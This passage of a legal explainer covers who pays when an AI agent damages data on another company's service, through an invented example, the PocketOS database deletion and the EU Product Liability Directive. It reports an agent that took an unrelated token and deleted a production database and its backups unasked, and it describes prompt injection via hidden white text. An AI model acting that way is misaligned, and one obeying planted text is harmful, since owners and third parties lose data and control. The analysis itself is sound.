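# Who is liable when an AI agent causes damage through another company's service

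## The parties, the permission chain and the basic rules of liability

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by giving commands to other software. Agents move files, run code, place orders and pay bills, often on services that belong to somebody else, such as a cloud host, a shop or a bank. When an agent destroys data there, or spends money it should not have spent, several companies and at least one person have usually contributed. Courts so far decide which of them has to pay mostly by applying general rules about contracts, carelessness, defective products and payments, few of which were written with agents in mind.

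An invented example introduces the parties. Maria keeps her files with a cloud storage company and lets her brother Tomas use the account. Tomas has stored the only scans of their parents' photographs there. Maria subscribes to a personal AI agent and tells it to tidy the folder "Drafts" and delete whatever is out of date. The agent works through Drafts, then continues into the next folder, where it deletes the scans.

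The *model provider* is the company that trains and supplies the AI model. The *agent developer* built the surrounding product, which lets the model act. Maria is the *deployer* because she put the agent to work and gave it access. In a firm, the firm would be the deployer, even if an employee typed the instruction. The storage company is the *tool operator* because it runs the outside service that carried out the deletion. Tomas did nothing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a person in his position the *recipient*, someone who experiences the AI's action without any part in producing it. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 involved much the same parties, with a business in Maria's place.

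One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains models, sells agents built on them and runs cloud storage, so an accident inside its own products might involve only Google and the customer.

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to roles that have similar names but different scopes. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. This includes both the model provider and the agent developer. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so Maria is not one. "Operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A storage company does not become any of these just because its servers receive an agent's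 command. Reed and colleagues, who find the Act's labels unhelpful, use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use. The word can therefore mean the customer or the business that sold to the customer, depending on the writer.

### From the instruction to the deleted file

Maria words the initial command, and she decided earlier what the agent could access. She can see her own request and whatever the agent's screen displays afterwards. Users know best what they want a system for, as Reed and colleagues observe, but they may not know about failure modes that companies further up the chain have already found.

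Her sentence goes to the agent developer's software, which passes it to the model. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for a security gateway, describes how the model then answers with a "tool call", which the surrounding software executes. A tool call is text that names a function and its arguments, such as "delete" and a file number. No file changes until other software acts on it. The model provider controls how the model is trained, and therefore how often it picks the wrong file. If the provider also hosts the model, the conversation passes through its machines, but the provider knows little about what the files are worth or who else relies on them.

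The agent software can still stop the command at this point. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes a nine-step loop between user, agent, model and tools, and identifies who is free to refuse at each step. Even a bad answer from the model has no effect unless the agent software carries it out. The agent developer can make that software ask Maria before every deletion, restrict it to Drafts, or do neither. The software has both Maria's sentence and the proposed deletion, so it can compare them, but the storage company never has both.

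Burgess concludes that the agent's owner bears ultimate responsibility. His argument is a theory of causation among independent actors, not an account of any country's law. It implies that the storage company shares some responsibility, since it comes after the agent in the chain and could also refuse. Burgess shifts most of that share back to the user through the service's terms and conditions.

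The agent software sends the storage service an access token, a digital key that shows the software may give commands there. Such tokens commonly come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who lets a printing service fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token with a set lifetime and scope, which is the set of actions and resources the token allows.

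Maria went through the same routine when she installed her agent, and the token she approved covers the whole account, including deletion. Her *agent permission*, meaning what she has authorised the agent to do, covers only out-of-date files in Drafts. The storage company contributed to this gap by choosing which scopes to offer, the agent developer by choosing which one to request, and Maria by clicking "allow".

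In the last step, the storage company's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program gives commands to another) receives the token and the command. Under OAuth, the company's server checks the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

Many agents now send their commands through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a protocol through which AI systems find and use outside tools and data in a consistent way. In July 2026 its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The sample request they published with that month's version contains the name of a tool, a search term, and the name and version of the calling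 program, but has no field for what the user originally typed. A storage company that received Maria's command in this form would learn that a program with her token had ordered the deletion of a certain file, but would learn nothing about Drafts.

Real chains are often longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of sub-agents, which do parts of the main agent's job and may hold their own credentials. It also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

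### Why a valid token does not prove what the user wanted

Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorisation determines what the caller may do. Surapani and colleagues keep the two apart because they fail differently, and they point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a particular request. In Maria's case both checks came out right on their own terms: the call did come from the agent she had connected, and the token did cover deletion. (Some services do not get even that far. Authorisation is optional in the specification of the Model Context Protocol, though a service that adopts it must reject tokens meant for anyone else.)

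Nobody checked whether Maria's request justified this call. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) treats that as a separate question, and one of its examples is a delete command that reaches beyond the intended targets. It proposes an extra layer of software that derives a policy from each request and tests every proposed call against that policy. The policy can narrow the token's scope but never widen it.

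*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects that any such check can only estimate intent, not verify it, because nobody can look into the user's mind afterwards to see whether the estimate was right. The objection holds for half of Maria's instruction, since no program can verify what she meant by "out of date". But software can test exactly whether a file is in "the folder Drafts", and the deleted scans were outside it. A court can also judge intent better than a server can at the moment of the call, since judges routinely decide what somebody meant from testimony and records.

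The storage company could also ask for confirmation before carrying out a command. MCP supports such requests, and its July 2026 version makes them practical for services that keep no connection open. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed the change because its tools could then check with the user before running a query that deletes data. But the reply comes back through the agent's own software, so the service has to trust that a person gave it. Being able to ask also does not settle whether the company has a legal duty to do so.

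### Error, excess and manipulation

The loss of the scans is a case of excess, because the agent went beyond what Maria had authorised but stayed within the token's scope. Two changes to the facts would each make it a different kind of case.

- Suppose the agent never leaves Drafts but deletes a letter that looked old and that Maria still needed. She had left that judgement to it, so this is an error within its permission.
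- Suppose Maria had saved a downloaded document in Drafts, and it contained a line in white type instructing any AI reader to empty the account. The agent does so. This is manipulation by an outsider, here through *prompt injection*: someone plants text in material that an agent will read, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction.

Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. They compare it to what security engineers call a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The stranger who wrote the white line doesn't have access to Maria's account, but doesn't need it because the agent does.

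The three cases lead to different legal arguments. A claim over the lost letter would depend on how good the agent had to be and how much risk Maria accepted when she left the choice to it. A claimant in the case of the scans can point to a definite boundary that somebody could have enforced. In the prompt injection case, the attacker is obviously at fault, but victims will seldom find the attacker, so they are likely to bring claims against the companies whose products let the text through. The three cases look the same to the storage company, which receives a valid token and a well-formed delete command in each.

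### What the victim can claim

An AI agent cannot be sued, because AI has no legal personality in English law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this was the premise of the draft of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement deals with unintended harm and does not bind the courts. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the final version divides civil liability into responsibilities that people take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, and those that the law imposes, mainly through tort (the law of civil wrongs).

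Maria has contracts with the agent developer and the storage company. She can claim against either for breach of contract, subject to any liability limits in the terms that the law allows. Tomas has no contract with any of them, so he has to rely on tort.

Tomas's usual route would be a negligence claim, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Against the agent developer, he would have to show that it owed people like him reasonable care, that it breached that duty by selling a file agent with no folder limit and no confirmation step, and that this breach caused him to lose the scans.

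Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Product liability is the main example. The text of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive published by the Council of the European Union requires a claimant to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A developer can therefore be liable despite taking every care, while a claim for a real loss may fail because the product met the safety standard.

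Liability also depends on the kind of loss. If a publisher had planned a book of the photographs and now loses the sales, it suffers *pure economic loss*, which is money lost without injury to its own person or property. English and American courts allow negligence claims for such loss only in narrow circumstances. It is debatable whether a deleted file counts as damaged property. The directive avoids this question for private users by listing the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes as a separate kind of damage.

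To establish causation, lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The scans would have survived if Maria had not clicked, the model had chosen differently, the missing check had been in place or the server had rejected the request, so everybody meets this test. Courts then narrow the field, chiefly by asking what the defendant could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. That seems too generous to defendants here, because negligence law generally requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its details. Nobody could have predicted the loss of these particular scans, but a developer who gives software the power to delete files can foresee that it will sometimes delete the wrong ones.

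### How the companies divide the bill

The amount Tomas can recover is a separate question from how the companies later share the cost. Suppose a specialist charges €9,000 to recover the scans, and a court holds both the agent developer and the model provider liable. The directive prescribes joint and several liability where more than one company is liable for the same damage, so Tomas may collect the whole €9,000 from either. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the model provider pays everything. If each company were liable only for its own share, Tomas would lose the developer's part.

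Now suppose the developer is solvent and pays Tomas his €9,000. It then has *recourse*, a claim against others who share responsibility. If the model provider is responsible for a third, the developer can claim €3,000 from it. If their supply contract caps such claims at €1,000, the developer may recover only that and bear the other €8,000 itself. Tomas gets €9,000 either way, because under the directive no contract can limit the injured person's claim.

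Reed and colleagues argue that no single party in an AI supply chain sees the whole system, and that placing the full burden on one makes it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. Their argument is about regulatory duties. For compensation, it applies more strongly to how the companies finally divide the loss among themselves than to the victim's claim, since Tomas knows less about the system than any of them. But that division depends heavily on bargaining. According to Burges Salmon, companies in the chain generally allocate liability mainly by contract and are free to set limits as they see fit. A small agent developer that accepts a large model provider's standard terms may therefore pay for errors that only the provider could have prevented through training.

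## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, to manage their reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its AI coding agent deleted the software's live database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere (which most people just call Cursor), and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore the model provider, Anysphere the agent developer, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the tool operator. The rental firms were in much the same position as Tomas with his scans.

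### The order of events

Most of the public record of that afternoon comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details one program uses to reach another. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway *volume*, the unit of storage that holds a database's files.

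The agent needed an access token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway's API a single command containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume. That volume held the live production database that customers used, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

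On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of them because every reservation from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

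Railway then recovered the data. Its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer is running again with everything restored. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, Cooper helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested, mainly the disrupted weekend and the work of rebuilding records by hand.

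Two details in the coverage need correcting. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database gives the 24th, which fits Crane's remark that Railway had promoted its service for AI agents the day before the deletion, on 23 April. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage, but that figure probably comes from Crane's wait for an answer from Railway. By the time he posted, his customers were already working from the three-month-old copy, with large gaps.

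Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply as a confession. The reply lists safety rules the agent had broken and attributes the deletion to a guess that it would affect only staging. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, objects that a language model cannot report its own reasoning and only produces a plausible answer from the text it has been given. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, but better evidence of which rules it had been given. One of those rules is narrower than Crane's account implies, because it forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. A call to Railway's API is not a git command, so the deletion violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its literal wording.

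### Where Crane and Railway disagree

The deletion was a case of excess, like the loss of Tomas's scans. The consultant Markus Brinsa writes in his commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the agent never exceeded the access it had been handed. "Handed" overstates it, because PocketOS left a token meant for another job where its agent could read it, whereas Maria approved a token for her agent.

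Crane and Railway agree about the command and about the missing confirmation step. Their main dispute is over whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane maintains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him that a token for domains could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

- An account token reaches everything in the account.
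- A workspace token reaches one team's workspace.
- A project token reaches one project, and can be limited to one environment within it.
- OAuth gives outside apps the particular permissions that a user approves.

PocketOS's token was the first and broadest kind. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but concedes that Railway's flow "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a Railway token and found no step for choosing its permissions. The token's scope depended on where in the product the user created it. Even the narrowest ordinary token could do anything within its environment.

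If that is right, Crane was wrong about environments, since PocketOS could have confined a token to staging, but he was right about operations. A token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have needed access to production, and it could then have deleted the production volume too. So I doubt that "the right scope" existed for this job, unless PocketOS had used OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps rather than a company's own scripts.

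They also describe the backups differently. Crane concluded that Railway kept them inside the volume, citing a line in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them *look* unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who have not set up their own. Abdelwahab does not identify which copy Railway used for the recovery. The distinction made little difference to PocketOS that weekend, since it could not reach either kind of backup and Railway could not yet promise anything.

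Railway admits that volumes deleted through its API were lost immediately and permanently, while users who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. This is the most damaging fact against the company. Abdelwahab calls the route the agent used a "legacy endpoint" and defends its logic on the grounds that automated scripts had long relied on the API doing what an authenticated caller told it to do.

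Cursor's part is harder to reconstruct. Crane quotes documentation that promised "Destructive Guardrails" against commands that could alter or destroy production systems. The Daily WTF reads the same documentation as saying only that Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools and asks a person to approve each action through an outside tool, unless the user has exempted that tool. It assumes that PocketOS had switched such protections off. In his post, Crane doesn't say whether anyone had turned on automatic execution or whether Cursor asked for approval. The agent sent its command as an ordinary web request, so the rule for outside tools may not have applied. Cursor's logs and PocketOS's settings could answer these questions, which affect the contract claim below.

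Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers and would deal with the model's share of the responsibility separately. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a public reply from Cursor or Anthropic, or of a lawsuit or settlement.

### What Railway changed

Within days Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab promised to make it clearer what each token can access. He recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, where tokens are short-lived, users choose which projects to expose, and the agent has a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because PocketOS's agent took a token from a file and called the API directly, and an MCP server doesn't prevent that as long as such tokens exist.

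Later additions help more with recovery. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), from September, describes a way to restore a database running Postgres, a common type, to an earlier moment from the command line. The restored copy goes into a separate service, so a mistaken restore does not overwrite the original. The same update lets agents reach the MCP server through the user's existing command-line login, which is convenient but makes the login's permissions more important.

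### What each company could have done

The table compares precautions that were available before 24 April. The last column shows whether each would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same.

| Company | Precaution | What it knew beforehand | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token out of files the agent could read | The token could change live domains; Crane denies knowing it could delete volumes | Yes, unless the agent found another token |
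| PocketOS | Have a person approve every command | It was letting an agent work with only written rules as a restraint in its own project | Probably, but the command identified the volume only by a code, not by name |
| PocketOS | Keep a daily copy with another host | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups | No, but it would have cut the missing data from three months to about a day |
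| Cursor | Make its software hold any deletion until a person approves | According to Crane, a Cursor employee had acknowledged a serious bug in an earlier restriction in December 2025 | Yes, if the software recognised a deletion inside a web request |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask when a credential fails | Its models make mistakes; it knew nothing about PocketOS's volumes | Uncertain: training lowers the odds without ruling the error out |
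| Railway | Offer tokens for one kind of action | According to Crane, users had asked for narrower tokens for years | Yes, if PocketOS had chosen one for domains only |
| Railway | Give the API the dashboard's 48-hour undo | It had already built the undo, and was promoting its service to users of AI agents | Yes for the data, perhaps after a short outage |

PocketOS's first precaution and Railway's last one look the strongest to me, partly because both took little effort. Railway's undo also didn't depend on the other three companies. It would work even if Crane chose the wrong token, the model misbehaved and Cursor failed to recognise a dangerous command.

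The Daily WTF is sceptical of Crane's demand that APIs ask for confirmation, since most cloud providers treat valid credentials as sufficient proof that the caller intends the request. This is a fair objection to a confirmation step, which could halt every automated script, but it has less force against a delay, because a script can keep running while the provider keeps the deleted data recoverable. Some customers will have good reasons to want data gone immediately, but Railway could offer that as a separate option. These points do not settle whether the law required Railway to provide the delay.

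### The contracts between the companies

PocketOS had contracts with Cursor and Railway, but probably not with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a company that builds a product on Claude is the customer, and that company's customers are "users". PocketOS would be Anthropic's customer only if it had connected Cursor to Claude with its own Anthropic API key.

Each contract contains an *indemnity*, a promise to pay the other side's costs if an outsider sues it over certain matters. The table sets out the main terms, based on Cursor's *Terms of Service* as of September 2026 and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026).

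| | Anthropic's terms for Cursor | Cursor's terms for PocketOS | Railway's enterprise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the agent's actions | The customer judges whether outputs suit its use and when a person should review them | The customer bears all risks of using the output, and of data loss if it turns on automatic execution | The customer answers for all use of its access and must make its own backups |
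| Warranty | "As is" | "As is" | "As is", apart from a promise not to include deliberately harmful code |
| Losses the company will not pay for | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, extra costs, lost revenue, and loss or recovery of data |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees, except for fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence |
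| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims over its data or prohibited uses | Claims over misuse, breach of the terms or the law, and its inputs | Claims resulting from its negligence, misconduct or unauthorised use |

Companies often revise their terms, so it matters which version applied at the time of the deletion. ConductAtlas, a service that archives terms, captured Cursor's on 29 April 2026, five days after the deletion. That version dated from 13 January and already put the risk of automatic execution on the user, though the cap may have been different then. ConductAtlas also lists a version of Anthropic's terms effective from 17 June 2025, and its *Provision record* describes the same 12-month cap and exclusion of lost data.

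PocketOS may also have been on Railway's ordinary terms instead of the enterprise agreement. Those terms also favor Railway, according to its published outline of the *Terms of Service*. They make customers responsible for their own credentials, cap damages, require customers to indemnify Railway, and send disputes to arbitration. Crane's complaint about the thirty-hour wait would also be difficult to turn into a contract claim on the mid-priced Pro plan, which offers help "usually within 72 hours" and no guaranteed service levels.

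Cursor's assumption-of-risk clause for automatic execution applies only to customers who have enabled that feature. If PocketOS hadn't enabled it, and Cursor ran the command without asking, Crane could argue that PocketOS never accepted this risk. Cursor would then rely on its broader clause, under which customers must evaluate whatever the product generates and bear the risks of using it. Crane would answer that nobody can evaluate a command they never saw. That seems a decent argument to me, but even if it succeeded, the liability cap would still apply.

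Railway's enterprise agreement contains a promise that fits the case, to maintain commercially reasonable safeguards against accidental or unauthorised alteration of customers' data. But the remedy is limited. If a customer reports a failure, Railway has thirty days to correct it or present a plan, and if it does neither, the customer may terminate the agreement. Railway changed the API within days, so PocketOS would probably not have gained even that right.

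### What PocketOS could recover by contract

Crane has not published a figure for his losses, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the deletion cost PocketOS $40,000, made up of $15,000 in wages for rebuilding bookings, $10,000 in refunds to rental firms and $15,000 in lost profit from customers who left. Suppose also that PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $300 a month, and that the caps in the table applied.

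Cursor's cap would be six months' fees, or $1,200, and Railway's would be twelve months' fees, or $3,600. If both companies paid the maximum, PocketOS would receive $4,800, or 12% of its loss, and bear the other $35,200 itself.

PocketOS would probably get less than that, because the exclusions apply before the caps. Railway's agreement excludes extra costs, lost revenue and data recovery, which together make up almost all of the $40,000. Cursor's terms exclude the lost profit and perhaps the refunds. The wages might count as a direct loss, so PocketOS could claim up to $1,200 for them, provided it hadn't accepted the risk by turning on automatic execution. On these assumptions, I expect a contract claim to recover between nothing and $1,200, which is less than a lawyer would charge to bring it.

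Under the exception for gross negligence, neither the exclusions nor the cap would protect Railway if a court found that it had shown an extreme lack of care, and PocketOS could claim the full $40,000. Railway would then argue that PocketOS had contributed to the loss by leaving the token in a file. Crane's best evidence would be that Railway had recognised the danger in its dashboard but left it in its API. I think this is better evidence of ordinary carelessness than of gross negligence, because the API worked as people writing scripts would expect and many other hosts' APIs work similarly.

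ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 13 August Cursor began requiring customers to bring claims in the courts of two Texas counties instead of in arbitration. The new clause is meant to cover disputes about earlier conduct too, so if PocketOS kept using the product, Cursor could invoke the clause against it. The terms also set deadlines of one year for federal claims and two years for state claims, which would expire in April 2027 and April 2028. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, as Cursor (2026) announced, but the September terms still name Anysphere as the contracting party.

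The rental firms have no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway. Suppose twenty of them lost $1,500 each that weekend, $30,000 in total. They can bring contract claims only against PocketOS, under whatever terms it gave them, and PocketOS can pass little or none of the loss on to the other three companies. Claims by the rental firms against those three would have to be based on tort or product liability law. The liability caps would not normally apply to these claims, because the rental firms never agreed to them.

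PocketOS could end up paying for an outside party's successful claim against Railway. Under the enterprise agreement, the customer must cover Railway's losses from outside claims that result from the customer's negligence, and Railway could argue that PocketOS was negligent in leaving a powerful token in a readable file. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so PocketOS could owe Railway the entire $30,000 plus legal costs, while Railway's own liability to PocketOS was capped at $3,600.

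## The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Victims who have no contract with the companies behind the agent, like PocketOS's rental firms, can try a product liability claim. In the EU, the current basis for such claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive of 1985. A directive requires member states to write its rules into their own law, so a victim sues under German or Hungarian law, for example, rather than under the directive itself. Article 3 forbids states from giving victims more or less protection than the directive provides, apart from a few listed options, so the directive's wording will largely decide cases in all 27 countries.

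The directive opens with numbered recitals, which explain the binding articles that follow and guide courts in interpreting them. Much of what matters for AI agents is in the recitals. No court has applied the new rules yet, because they cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

### Why cloud software is a product

Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. Lawyers had disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software. Under recital 13, software is a product however it is supplied, so this includes programs that run in the cloud. Maria's agent is therefore a product even if she never installed anything. Its developer is the "manufacturer", and so is any company that puts its own name on an agent somebody else built.

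The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of e-books and media files, or bare source code. It also exempts free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption ends if the makers charge for the software or collect personal data for anything beyond its security, compatibility or interoperability. This will matter for agents, because many of their tools are in public repositories. If an agent developer builds a hobbyist's free connector into a paid product and the connector deletes the wrong files, the developer is liable under recital 15, not the hobbyist.

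Recital 17 keeps "services as such" outside the directive, while recital 13 includes software that a company supplies as a service. A storage company lets customers use its software over a network and also stores their files. If courts emphasise the software, the company is the manufacturer of a product, but if they emphasise the storage, it can be strictly liable only where its service forms part of somebody else's product. Recital 13 supports treating an API, which carries out commands without human involvement, as a product, but the text does not settle the point.

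### When an outside API becomes part of the agent

A *component* is any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or inter-connected with it. The definition includes a *related service*, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Examples in Recital 17 include live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge.

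The manufacturer of a product is liable for a defective component only if the component was integrated or connected under the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control if it makes the connection itself, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. It also keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. The developer of an AI agent is therefore liable for a defective outside API, as a component, if the agent would lose a function without the API and the developer made or approved the connection.

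Suppose the developer of Maria's agent wrote its connection to one storage service and sells the agent as a photo and file organiser for that service. The agent could not organise anything without the storage API, and the developer controlled the integration, so the API is a related service and a component.

Now suppose the developer sells a general assistant with an empty field in its settings for an MCP server address, and Maria enters the address of her storage company's server. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. The API is then outside the developer's control. It may not even be a related service, since the assistant can work with another storage company and still do everything it was sold to do.

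Most real products are somewhere between the two. A developer might offer a gallery of fifty outside services, each with a sign-in button. Under recital 18, a manufacturer has control of an outside service if it presents the service as part of its product. Recital 50 gives the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The makers of the television and the app are both liable for defects in the app. By that standard, the fact that Maria pressed the button herself does not settle whether the developer had control. The developer probably would have control if it advertised that the agent tidies files in her particular storage service, but probably not if it only included the service in a list of compatible ones.

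Tool operators have a decent argument that their services are not components. Recital 17 justifies including related services because they determine a product's safety as much as its parts do. Traffic data changes what a navigation system does, whereas an agent acts on a storage service, just as a drill acts on a wall without the wall being a component of the drill. But Article 4 requires only that the service be connected to the product and that the product depend on it. In practice, the storage service also influences the agent, which reads folder names and error messages from the API before choosing its next step. Recital 17's exclusion of internet access gives tool operators little help, because it is based on the manufacturer's lack of control over internet providers, and a developer does choose the storage company it builds in.

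On the PocketOS facts, Railway was not a component of Cursor. The agent found a token in a file and sent Railway an ordinary web request, so Cursor had at most made the connection technically possible. Recital 36 could still allow a claim against a company in Railway's position, because the maker of something connected outside the main manufacturer's control can be liable if that thing is a product in its own right. Whether Railway's service is a product depends on the unsettled line between software and services.

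Being a component does not make anybody liable by itself. The component must also be defective.

### How a court would judge a defect

Courts judge whether a product is safe enough by what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what Maria personally hoped for. Article 7 requires them to consider all the circumstances.

Maria's agent went outside the folder she had named. An ordinary buyer can surely expect a file agent to respect such a limit, or at least to ask before crossing it. An on-screen notice that AI makes mistakes would not excuse the developer, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes use by people who are not concentrating, so the developer must also account for users who click "allow" without reading the list of permissions. The claim is weaker for the letter that the agent wrongly judged to be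 out of date, because nobody can expect perfect judgement about old letters. A court would more readily find the agent defective if its deletions could not be undone.

Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect on a product of other products that can be expected to be used with it. The agent's developer therefore has to design for storage services that execute a valid delete command immediately. If the storage software is also a product, the storage company has to account for agents, which will now foreseeably connect to its API and send some wrong commands. This factor is probably the Directive's best basis for arguing that an API without an undo is defective. But under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or appears later. A claimant could use Railway's dashboard undo and its later change to the API as evidence, but neither would be enough alone.

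Disputes over foreseeability complicate negligence claims but matter much less under the directive, so a developer gains little by showing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and according to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

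Security weaknesses, including vulnerability to prompt injection, can also be defects, and a breach of the AI Act or of EU security law can be evidence of a defect. A product whose purpose is to prevent damage is also defective if it fails to do so. This would apply to a separately sold filter that is supposed to block dangerous agent commands but lets one through.

### Whom the victim can sue

Under Article 8, the victim can sue the manufacturer of the defective product. The manufacturer of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective. If either company is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

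This part of the directive fits physical goods better than software. If an American company sells an agent to Europeans directly through its website, there may be no importer. The fulfilment service provider is next in line for liability, but that term covers businesses that store, pack, address or dispatch goods. Tomas might then have to sue the American developer and enforce the judgment abroad. A reseller in the EU is liable only if nobody can identify an EU-based defendant and the reseller doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

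The list does not include deployers as such, but a business that deploys an agent can become a manufacturer, most obviously by selling the agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns French companies. It also becomes one if it *substantially modifies* another manufacturer's product without its consent and then supplies the product or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a substantial modification is an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type that also creates or increases a hazard. Giving a read-only agent permission to delete data might qualify.

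Someone who builds software only for internal use can also count as a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own desktop tools with Claude Code, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive does not cover those tools because only he uses them. He also argues that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer. He is right about the tax adviser, who only uses a product, but may be wrong about his tools. Under Article 4, anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer, and first use in the course of business amounts to putting it into service. A firm that builds an agent in-house and runs it on private customers' files could face strict liability for what the agent destroys.

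### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant bears the burden of proof, but in an agent case most of the evidence is on the companies' servers. Article 9 gives a claimant with a plausible case the right to demand relevant evidence from the defendant. The defendant may have to compile new documents, and the court can order it to present the evidence in an understandable form. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. Defendants have a similar right, so a developer could ask a claimant for the conversation with the agent.

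Article 9's disclosure rules apply to the parties to the case, and Recital 43 leaves evidence held by third parties to national rules. In Tomas's case, the agent developer, the model provider and the storage company each hold some of the records. If he sues only the developer, he may find it hard to get the other two companies' records, which gives him a practical reason to sue all three.

Courts must presume a defect in several situations:

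- The defendant fails to disclose what Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes products that lack the logging the law demands.
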